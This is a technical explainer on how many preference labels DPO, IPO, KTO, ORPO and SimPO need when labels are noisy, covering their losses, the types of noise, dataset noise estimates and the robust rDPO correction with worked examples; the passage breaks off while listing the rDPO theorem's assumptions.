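# How much data do DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO need when preference labels are noisy, and does training converge?

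## What do the five algorithms optimise, and what would a guarantee promise?

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training. People (or another AI system) compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response they picked. In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Since 2023 researchers have published many methods that skip both steps and train the language model on the labels with an ordinary supervised loss. Five of these direct preference algorithms often appear in comparisons: direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds ratio preference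 optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO).

Preference labels are expensive and some are wrong, so anyone training with one of these methods wants to know how many labels are enough and whether training will settle on a sensible result. Theorists have partial answers, mostly for DPO. Understanding them takes some background, because the five losses measure different things and "converges" has different meanings in different theorems.

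### From labels to the DPO loss

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, the response y_w that the annotator preferred, and the response y_l that the annotator rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used datasets including 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending in two candidate responses and a human label. The model being trained is the policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. It starts from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning on good responses.

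The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the labels to scores. It assumes that every response has a score r(x,y), its reward, and that

P(annotator prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The probability of each label depends only on the gap between the scores. At a gap of 0, each response gets 50% of the labels. The better response gets 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. The gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1−p)).

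RLHF looks for a policy with a high average score that stays close to the reference policy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability where π_ref had put little. The objective is to maximise the average of r(x,y) under π, minus β times this divergence. A large β keeps the policy on a short lead.

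A toy example with one prompt and three possible responses shows the trade-off. Responses A, B and C have true scores 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the reference policy's objective value is its average score, 0.70, because it has no penalty for differing from itself. A policy that always answers C has an average score of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so its objective value is 0.39. This is worse than not training, so the optimum lies between these two policies.

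To find it, merge the reward into the logarithm inside the KL term. The objective turns into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt), where

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match, so π_opt is the one and only maximiser. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the argument out line by line. In the toy case the weights are 0.5, 0.3e = 0.815 and 0.2e² = 1.478. They sum to Z = 2.793, and the optimal probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. This policy earns log Z = 1.03.

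For a real language model nobody can compute Z, since the sum runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for r instead:

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, the score that a policy assigns to a response through its own probabilities. In the toy case the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true scores shifted down by 1.03. The shift is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. So Z cancels. What remains is the margin

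h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

and the model's predicted probability that y_w beats y_l is σ(βh). Fitting that prediction to the labels by maximum likelihood gives

DPO loss = −log σ(βh), averaged over the dataset.

This is logistic regression with βh as the score. When training starts, π equals π_ref, so h is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Each gradient step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with a weight proportional to σ(−βh), so the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the largest weights.

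Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policies whatever the preferences, provided that the loss used to fit the reward has a minimum at finite scores. The Bradley-Terry assumption only adds a reason to treat the fitted scores as the annotators' own. The condition about finite scores fails easily. If every label on a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as h goes to infinity, whatever the value of β. If 80% of people prefer one response and the dataset has three labels on the pair, all three will favour that response 51% of the time.

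### The other four losses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to stop that runaway. They drop the Bradley-Terry model and maximise the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's response to one from the policy that collected the data, minus τ times the KL divergence. Here τ has the role that β has in RLHF. The loss on a pair is

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))².

The target is 1/(2τ) because each labelled pair enters the calculation twice, once in the order winner-loser with a target of 1/τ and once in reverse with a target of 0. The sum (h − 1/τ)² + h² is smallest halfway between them. The target margin is therefore 5 when τ = 0.1 and 0.5 when τ = 1, and the loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Their published formula has an extra factor τ in front, which doesn't change the minimiser. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives (βh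 − 1)² instead. That loss has the same minimiser if β = 2τ, so copying a setting unchanged from one paper to the other puts the target margin off by a factor of two.

KTO needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from single responses that someone has marked good or bad, and borrow from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky the idea that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against a reference point. Write u for log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] and z₀ for the reference point. Then

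KTO loss on a good response = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(u − z₀))]

KTO loss on a bad response = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))],

where λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts (both are 1 by default). In principle z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. In practice Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it within each small batch: they match every prompt with the response to a different prompt, average u over the mismatched pairs and replace a negative result with zero. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They also hold z₀ fixed when they compute the gradient, although it changes with the policy, so a KTO step is not quite a gradient step on the loss as written. To train on an ordinary preference dataset, they mark every y_w good and every y_l bad, and call this assumption naive themselves.

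ORPO and SimPO do not use a reference policy. Both replace the probability of a whole response with a per-token average, P(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens (roughly, word pieces) in the response. Without this averaging, long responses would have low probabilities simply because they are long.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss. With P_w and P_l for the averages of the two responses,

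ORPO loss = −log P_w − λ · log σ( log[P_w/(1−P_w)] − log[P_l/(1−P_l)] ).

The "odds" in ORPO's name are the odds that the model generates a response, whereas "log-odds" nearly everywhere else in this literature refers to the odds that an annotator prefers it. If P_w = 0.5 and P_l = 0.4, the fine-tuning term is 0.69 and the logarithmic penalty is 0.51. Hong and colleagues multiplied that penalty by a λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred response in such a pair.

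Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to the reference policy on other grounds. When a model generates text, it tends towards responses with a high average log-probability, and the reference policy has no part in that, so DPO trains one quantity and generation uses another. Their loss is

SimPO loss = −log σ(β log P_w − β log P_l − m),

with a target margin m that the winner has to clear. For the same pair as before and with β = 2, the winner leads by 0.45. If m = 0.5 that lead is too small, and the loss is 0.72, slightly worse than a coin toss would score without the margin. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and m between 0.5 and 1.5. The β in this formula only scales the scores. No KL penalty stands behind it, and they report that a small learning rate and varied data kept the policy near its starting point anyway.

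| Algorithm | Labels | Reference policy | Shape of the loss | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | logistic in βh | Bradley-Terry |
| IPO | pairs | yes | squared distance of h from 1/(2τ) | none |
| KTO | single responses, good or bad | yes | S-shaped, flat at both ends | none for pairs; a value function for single responses |
| ORPO | pairs | no | fine-tuning loss plus a logistic term | Bradley-Terry in form, with the log odds of generation as the score |
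| SimPO | pairs | no | logistic, shifted by m | Bradley-Terry with a margin, and average log-probability as the score |

ORPO's entry in the last column describes only the formula. Hong and colleagues introduce the penalty to discourage unwanted styles during fine-tuning and do not derive it from a theory of how annotators choose.

### What a theorem could bound

A proof that one of these algorithms "works" with n labels has to show that some quantity is small. The literature uses three such quantities.

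The easiest to bound is the error in predicting preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define contextual preference accuracy as the share of fresh comparisons in which the sign of h agrees with the annotator, with half credit for ties. They then show, with standard tools from classification theory, that low logistic loss implies good accuracy:

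accuracy shortfall ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

The shortfall is measured against the best accuracy that any predictor could reach, and the excess loss against the lowest achievable loss. The bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only that accuracy is within 14 percentage points of the best. Guaranteeing that it is within one point requires an excess loss of 0.00005.

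Other theorems assume that some true parameter vector generated the labels, and bound the distance between it and the fitted one. The typical setting is the log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of prompt and response, up to normalisation. Such a result is stronger than one about accuracy, but it also requires that the parameters affect the observed labels. If the two responses in every pair have the same tone, no number of labels will show how much annotators care about tone. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, so the labels can never determine a reward's absolute level. They also show that this does no harm, since all such rewards have the same optimal policy.

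Developers usually want a policy that writes good responses. The suboptimality gap measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, as the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. This is the hardest of the three quantities to control, because the learned policy's expected reward is averaged over its own responses, and the dataset may contain few like them.

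In the toy case, suppose the dataset compares only A and B, and B wins 73% of the time, as its score advantage of 1 implies. The policy from before, with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, minimises the DPO loss on these data exactly, and its margin for B over A is 1, the correct value. But A's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.179 and B's from 0.3 to 0.292. If C is the best response, both should fall, and the average score rises from 0.70 to 1.35. If C is a bad response with a score of −2, the average score drops from −0.10 to −0.77. The annotators never saw C, so the dataset, loss and margin are the same in both cases, and the labels cannot be used to tell them apart.

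The general reason, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), is that the DPO and IPO losses constrain only the ratio of two probabilities, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy, so each probability can still drift.

A policy can have the correct margin and still make the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the optimal DPO policy can favour the response that most annotators reject, if the majority is small and the reference policy favours that response strongly enough. In the toy case, the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. If 60% of annotators prefer B and β = 1, the optimal DPO policy gives B only 0.9 times the probability of A. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the corresponding result for IPO in *Preference Learning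 Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. With τ = 1 the target margin is 0.5, and a policy with zero IPO loss on the pair still makes A marginally more likely than B. The effect also occurs in practice. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, y_w had a higher average log-probability than y_l in only about half of the training triples.

The theory handles unseen responses through coverage, which measures how well the responses in the data represent those that the policies being compared would write. Raheja and Pochhi measure it by averaging the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over the responses that π gives, where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Global coverage means that this average stays below some constant for every policy, and partial coverage means that it does so for the optimal policy. If the toy dataset's responses came from the reference policy,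 the average would be 1.75 for the optimal policy and 5 in the worst case, a policy that always answers C. If response C never appears in the data, the worst case is infinite. A language model has a vast number of possible responses, most of them with a tiny probability under any μ, so a global constant is either enormous or does not exist. Guarantees about reward usually contain a coverage constant, and its size often determines whether they are useful in practice.

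### Where the error comes from

The excess loss of a trained policy has three sources. Approximation error arises when even the best policy in the class cannot reproduce the true preference probabilities. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample of labels instead of the whole population. Optimisation error arises when training stops before minimising the training loss.

Wills and colleagues put all of them into one bound for DPO. With high probability, the excess loss is at most the sum of

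- a term for the limited capacity of the network, which shrinks as the network grows;
- a term for preferences that no score function can reproduce, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a larger network does not reduce;
- two estimation terms, one that depends on how flexible the network class is and another equal to 2M·√(log(2/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of labels, α the accepted chance of failure and M a constant set by the range of the scores;
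- the optimisation error.

The first two together are the approximation error. The theorem applies to simple feed-forward networks that have clipped scores and take the prompt and response as a point in a bounded region of space. It therefore covers no actual language model, but it illustrates how such guarantees are calculated. If scores are clipped to between −1 and 1, which gives M = 2.13, the accepted chance of failure is 5%, and every other term is zero, then the last estimation term is 0.058 with 10,000 labels. By the inequality for accuracy, this puts the policy within 34 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing that it is within 5 points requires about 21 million labels.

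That last number is a sample complexity, meaning the number of labelled comparisons that is enough to bring a given error below a given level with high probability. It is an upper bound, so a trained model may well need fewer. Its growth rate is more informative than its size. In this bound, halving the accuracy shortfall multiplies the number of labels by sixteen, because the derivation takes the square root of the error twice. Stronger assumptions can give a slower growth rate, and much of the work on DPO is a search for such assumptions.

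"Convergence" can refer to two of the three sources. Optimisation convergence means that gradient steps approach a minimiser of the loss on the available data. Statistical convergence means that the minimiser approaches the target as the data grow. Neither implies the other. Gradient descent can find the exact minimiser for fifty labels, but that minimiser may be far from the target. A minimiser with excellent statistical properties is of little use if training stops far from it.

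The number of comparisons DPO needs depends on estimation error. Optimisation error covers whether gradient descent converges and what early stopping changes, and approximation error arises when no reward function fits the preferences. Wrong labels raise estimation error because they make each comparison less informative. They also change the probabilities that the loss is fitting, which more data will not fix unless the loss corrects for the wrong labels. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO have different losses and therefore different minimisers, so a bound proved for DPO does not carry over to them, and each loss needs its own analysis of all three errors. All three errors measure loss on comparisons like those in the dataset, so they do not capture whether a policy that predicts preferences well also writes good responses. Turning them into a statement about reward takes a separate argument about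 coverage.

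## What counts as noise in preference labels, and what does it do to the target?

A label can favour the worse response even when the annotator made no mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses' scores differ by 1, the worse one is preferred in 27% of labels. DPO needs those labels because, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, the choice probabilities reflect how strong a preference is as well as its direction. If annotators always chose the better response, score gaps of 1 and 10 would produce identical labels.

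Let p be the probability that annotators would prefer y to y′ if they judged carefully and were typical of the people the model will serve. Let q be the probability that the dataset records that preference. The labels are noisy when q differs from p, so randomness alone does not make them noisy. q can differ from p for at least five reasons.

### Five ways for q to differ from p

Most theorems deal with uniform random flips, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define an ε-mislabelled dataset as a clean one in which each label flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. A recorded preference for y is then either a true one that survived or a false one that flipped:

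q = (1−ε)p + ε(1−p) = ε + (1−2ε)p.

The formula uses the same rate for both directions of error. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that this loses no generality, because swapping the order of the two responses also swaps the label. The argument holds if the order is random. For example, if an annotator wrongly rejects the response on the left 10% of the time and the one on the right 30% of the time, random ordering gives every pair a flip rate of 20%.

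Labelling errors are probably more likely when two responses are close in quality. Im and Li model this with the ω-uncertain dataset, in which the label favours y with probability σ((r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/ω), where r is the true reward. Setting ω = 1 gives plain Bradley-Terry, and a large ω makes every label close to a coin toss. Setting ω = 2 has the same effect on q as a flip rate of 24% when the reward gap is 1, 15% when it is 3 and 7% when it is 5. The labels still follow Bradley-Terry with every reward divided by ω, so training DPO on them gives the policy that clean data would give with β multiplied by ω. A developer who knew ω could therefore cancel the effect by dividing β by ω.

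Annotators can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) studied a dialogue dataset. In one example, a user wants more ideas for a trip to San Diego, and one response suggests Legoland and the zoo while the other suggests shopping and craft beer. Here q mostly depends on who the annotators are. If half of them have log-odds of 3 for one response and the other half have −3, then q is 0.5 and the optimal DPO margin is zero, which matches neither group's preferences. Whether to call this noise depends on whose preferences the developer wants the model to follow.

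Systematic bias pushes errors in one direction. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, allow for it with two flip rates, both of which can vary from pair to pair:

q = (1−ε₀)p + ε₁(1−p),

where ε₀ is the chance that a true preference for y turns into a label for y′, and ε₁ the chance of the reverse. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two responses, but annotators switch 30% of those preferences to the longer one and never err the other way. Then q is 0.42. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, yet the majority has changed sides, which uniform flips cannot do at any rate below 50%.

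Deliberate tampering is the hardest kind of noise to summarise with a rate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) raises the possibility that some evaluators mislabel maliciously, and treats corrupted labels as outliers in otherwise sound data. If someone reverses every label on a topic that makes up 5% of a dataset, the average flip rate is only 5%, but on that topic a response that 95% of people prefer loses 95% of its comparisons.

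### What flips do to DPO's target

Take one pair and imagine unlimited labels on it. With u = βh, the average DPO loss is

−q log σ(u) − (1−q) log σ(−u).

Its derivative is σ(u) − q, so the minimum is at u = log(q/(1−q)). Qu and colleagues point out that this is the log-odds of the noisy labels, which differs from the clean log-odds whenever q differs from p. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the wrong number more precise. With ε = 0.2, the optimum moves as follows.

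| True probability p | Clean log-odds | Observed probability q | Noisy log-odds | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

Strong preferences shrink most, because q can never exceed 1−ε. At ε = 0.2, that caps the log-odds at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so a pair with 99% agreement gets a smaller margin than a pair with 80% agreement would get without the flips. Near an even split, the log-odds are multiplied by about 1−2ε. Because the amount of shrinkage depends on p, changing β cannot undo it, although it can for ω-uncertain labels.

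If ε is below 0.5, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so the optimal margin keeps the correct sign. With unlimited labels, accuracy at predicting the majority preference therefore need not suffer, but the noise still changes how far the policy moves. With β = 1 and p = 0.95, DPO trained on clean labels multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by 19. With 20% of labels flipped, the multiplier is 3.3.

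Liang and colleagues state the shift as a theorem. They assume random symmetric flips at a rate ε below 50% and analyse the minimiser of the expected loss, so the result excludes estimation error. The optimal policy's predicted preference probability is p + (1−2p)ε, which is the earlier formula rearranged, and it differs from the true probability p by 2ε·|p − ½|. With ε = 0.2, the difference is 18 percentage points at p = 0.95 and 12 at p = 0.8.

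The theorem requires a policy that can match q on every pair, which is plausible when each prompt has only one pair. With more pairs per prompt, such a policy may not exist, because Bradley-Terry preferences are in general no longer Bradley-Terry after flips. In the toy example with responses A, B and C, 20% flips turn score gaps of 1 (A to B), 1 (B to C) and 2 (A to C) into log-odds of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. No policy has those three margins, because the margin from A to C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.14.

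### How noisy are real datasets?

Im and Li write that HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, contains more than 25% noise. The two sources they cite mainly measured disagreement.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that these labels may be incorrect, and Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, also call a negative gap a "possible mis-label". But Bradley-Terry randomness could produce the same figure without any labeling mistakes. If every pair had a true score gap of 1.1, 25% of the labels would contradict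 even a perfect reward model.

Some of the labels do look wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched only 16% of the original labels on the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 96% on the 500 pairs with the most positive gaps. This isn't proof of error either, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases that the annotators did not have.

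The other source is a 2025 position paper from Yeh's group, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, which builds on the group's 2024 study. In that study, Yeh and colleagues compared the HH-RLHF labels with the rankings of eight reward models trained on other data. Of the labels, 7.1% matched none of the models' rankings and another 18.7% matched only one to three, for a total of 25.8%. This total again measures disagreement, but with models rather than people.

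For the position paper, three members of the lab also relabelled 160 pairs, and the majority judged the rejected response better in 25% of them. They called both responses bad in another 25%. Fleiss's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46. The first 25% is the closest figure to an error rate, but it probably overstates the rate in the full dataset. The 2024 study describes a relabelling exercise of the same size, with an identical breakdown of causes, that used 40 pairs from each of four groups sorted by agreement with the reward models. If the sample is the same, pairs on which no reward model agreed with the label make up a quarter of it, compared with 7% of the dataset.

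Where the relabellers overruled a label that no reward model supported, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. Such mistakes make up at most about 4.5% of the whole dataset. Where the relabellers disagreed among themselves, mistakes explained 2% of cases. Almost all the rest came from different criteria or thresholds for a good answer, and from questions with no objective answer.

Yeh and Li indirectly tested whether labels flagged as noisy are actually wrong. They flagged every pair on which more than half of six reward models scored the rejected response higher, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO after either deleting the flagged pairs or reversing their labels. If the flagged labels were wrong, reversing them should help at least as much as deleting the pairs. Deleting raised the average reward of the model's responses on all four datasets. Reversing raised it only on HH-RLHF, and cut it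 from 6.3 to 3.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Many of the flagged labels outside HH-RLHF were therefore presumably correct, or belonged to pairs with no clear winner. However, the rewards were also computed by a reward model, which may make the same errors as the six used for flagging.

More recent measurements also mostly report agreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closest to isolating error by splitting human-verified pairs into objective ones, whose labels are uncontroversial, and subjective ones. People who relabelled them without language model tools matched the verified label on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective pairs. The 19% mismatch on objective pairs is hard to explain by differences in taste, although the verified labels could be wrong. A language model working alone matched the verified label on 75% of the objective pairs and 63% of the subjective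 pairs.

In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, agreement among human annotators approached 80%. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement was lower, at 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers and 73% among OpenAI's labellers. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn and were unanimous about 25% of the time, but they had more than two ratings to choose from, which made unanimity harder to reach than in a pairwise choice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text annotation in general, finds that language models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about, which suggests that the disagreement comes more from ambiguity in the texts than from error.

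### Can the labels reveal the flip rate?

A developer who knows ε can correct the loss for it, but agreement rates alone don't reveal ε, because mistakes and real differences in preference can produce the same rate. Suppose two annotators agree on about 80% of pairs. This could happen if everyone has the same true preference and flips it at a rate of ε = 11%, since agreement is then (1−ε)² + ε². It could also happen if nobody makes mistakes but 11% of people prefer the other response.

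The ambiguity remains even with unlimited labels. A pair with q = 0.68 may have p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, or p = 0.95 and ε = 0.3, or p = 0.68 and no flips. The correct log-odds in these cases are 1.39, 2.94 and 0.75, but the labels look the same in all three. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes even q hard to estimate. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such a label is a single draw from a yes-no distribution.

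Individual flips are also hard to pick out by their high loss during training. Liang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is reliably lower on a correct label than on a flipped one only when the policy's predicted probabilities are already close to their final values. With 30% flips and true probabilities of 60%, they must be within 4 percentage points of those values. A half-trained model is unlikely to be that close on every pair.

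Separating flips from honest uncertainty takes outside information or an extra assumption. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging several labels per pair. The average estimates q rather than p, but it does limit ε. Since q cannot exceed 1−ε, a pair on which 98% of a large number of labels agree rules out a uniform flip rate above 2%. Asking the same person twice can reveal more about ε. If that person's preference is stable and the slips are independent, the two answers match with probability (1−ε)² + ε², whatever other people prefer. But Kim and colleagues list changes in a person's judgement over time as a separate source of noise, and this test would count a genuine change of mind as a slip. Repetition also misses any bias that all annotators share. The language models in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which shows that they are consistent but not that they are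 right.

Known-answer items, pairs on which the correct choice is beyond dispute, measure errors directly. If annotators get 40 out of 200 wrong, the flip rate is about 20%, give or take 5.5 points. But such items are easy, so their error rate can understate the noise on closer pairs. If the labels are ω-uncertain with ω = 2, annotators will get 8% of items with a score gap of 5 wrong, while the equivalent flip rate on pairs with a gap of 1 is 24%.

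Qu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a set of clean labels can be used to reweight the noisy ones so that DPO recovers its clean optimum. For p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, each label for the preferred response would get 1.88 times the weight of a label for the other. The proof requires every pair to have some chance of entering the clean set, so a set drawn only from easy items does not meet its conditions.

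The remaining option is to restrict the rewards. If true preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A against C must equal the sum of those for A against B and B against C. In the toy example, the observed log-odds for A against C are 0.99, but the other two sum to 1.14. The only flip rate below 50% that makes the corrected log-odds add up is 20%. For a dataset with one pair per prompt, the reward function needs few enough parameters that labels on different prompts constrain one another. The estimated flip rate depends on the restriction being correct, because any real departure from Bradley-Terry is counted as flips. This method also can't detect ω-uncertain labels, since they fit Bradley-Terry perfectly.

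## How many noisy comparisons does DPO need in the simplest setting?

If a developer knows the flip rate, perhaps from known-answer items, and it is the same for every pair, a small change to the DPO loss removes the bias that the flips cause. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call the changed method robust DPO (rDPO) and prove a bound, which depends on the flip rate, on the number of labels it needs. Setting the flip rate to zero gives a bound for ordinary DPO, which they believe was the first.

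### Correcting the loss

As before, let u = βh be the policy's log-odds for the response marked as preferred. The DPO loss on the pair is ℓ(u) = −log σ(u), and reversing the label changes it to ℓ(−u). The rDPO loss combines the two:

rDPO loss = [(1−ε)·ℓ(u) − ε·ℓ(−u)] / (1−2ε).

With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss on the label as seen, minus 0.33 times the loss on the reversed label.

The rDPO loss, averaged over the label flips, equals the DPO loss on the true label. Let L be the DPO loss on the true label and L′ the DPO loss on its reverse. With probability 1−ε the observed label is correct, and the rDPO loss is [(1−ε)L − εL′]/(1−2ε). With probability ε the label is flipped, and the rDPO loss is [(1−ε)L′ − εL]/(1−2ε). In the numerator of the average, the L′ terms have weights −ε(1−ε) and +ε(1−ε), so they cancel. L has weight (1−ε)² − ε² = 1−2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves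 L. The argument doesn't depend on the logistic function, so the same correction works for IPO's squared loss and others.

If the developer supplies the correct ε and a pair has unlimited labels, the rDPO minimiser satisfies σ(u) = (q−ε)/(1−2ε), which equals the true probability p. In the earlier example with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this raises the log-odds from 0.75 back to 1.39.

Since ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, the loss also has a simpler form:

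rDPO loss = ℓ(u) − u·ε/(1−2ε).

The rDPO loss is the DPO loss minus a term linear in u. In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(−u), which fades to zero as the policy fits the label. In rDPO, the weight is σ(−u) + ε/(1−2ε), so it never falls below 0.33 when ε = 0.2, or below 2 when ε = 0.4. Every label, including the flipped ones, therefore keeps changing the policy even after the policy fits it. These updates are correct on average because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

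With few labels, rDPO may not recover the correct log-odds. For example, suppose a single pair has p = 0.8, ten labels and ε = 0.4. If six labels favour one response, the formula gives (0.6−0.4)/0.2 = 1, which means infinite log-odds. If seven do, it gives 1.5, which is not a probability, and the loss falls without limit as u grows. Only a 5–5 split, which has a 23% chance, gives a finite minimiser. So rDPO needs a cap on the parameters or parameters that many pairs share, preferably both.

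### Label smoothing does a different job

Before rDPO, practitioners dealt with noisy labels by smoothing them. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed this in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO):

cDPO loss = (1−ε)·ℓ(u) + ε·ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + εu.

The sign of the second term is the only real difference from rDPO, and it reverses the effect. On a single label the cDPO loss has its minimum at u = log((1−ε)/ε), or 1.39 when ε = 0.2, so the policy can't run away. But flips have already pulled the observed probability towards one half, and smoothing pulls it further. For a pair with p = 0.8, where the correct log-odds are 1.39, the three losses have these minimisers when labels are unlimited:

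| Flip rate ε | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

cDPO is therefore a guard against overfitting and does not correct the labels.

Another option is to write down the exact probability of each noisy label, (1−ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u), and maximise the likelihood. This loss is a biased estimate of the clean DPO loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but its minimiser is still correct when labels are unlimited. The practical problem is that the loss can have too little curvature when the flip rate is high. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, studied it where annotators randomise their own answers to protect their privacy, which produces exactly uniform flips. Their error bound for it holds only if log((1−ε)/ε) exceeds the largest log-odds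 that the model permits, because the proof needs that curvature. If log-odds can reach 2, the flip rate has to be below 12%. They designed a corrected loss to avoid this limit. The rDPO loss also avoids it, because for a log-linear policy it is a convex function minus a linear one and so stays convex at any flip rate.

Unbiasedness has a cost in variance. Flips add a variance of ε(1−ε)u²/(1−2ε)² to the rDPO loss on a pair, which is 0.44u² at ε = 0.2 and 6u² at ε = 0.4. When data are scarce, the uncorrected loss can be the better choice. For one pair with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, DPO's predicted probability is 12 points too low however many labels there are, while rDPO's is right on average but has 1.67 times the standard error. The mean squared errors are equal at about 27 labels. Below that number DPO is more accurate, even though it is converging to the wrong answer. (This treats rDPO's impossible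 estimates above 1 as they stand. Clipping them would lower the break-even point.)

### The theorem and its assumptions

The simplest version of the rDPO theorem rests on the following conditions.

- The prompts are independent draws, and both responses in each pair come from the reference policy.
- True preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards no larger than r_max.
- Each label flips independently with the same known probability ε, which is below 0.5.
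- The policy is log-linear with d parameters, and the class contains the optimal policy. Features and parameters are bounded, and the parameters sum to zero, to rule out different parameters that imply the same preferences.
- The reference policy has feature coverage: its responses vary along every combination of features.
- Training finds the exact minimiser of the rDPO loss.

The last condition makes this a result about statistical convergence, with no optimisation error.

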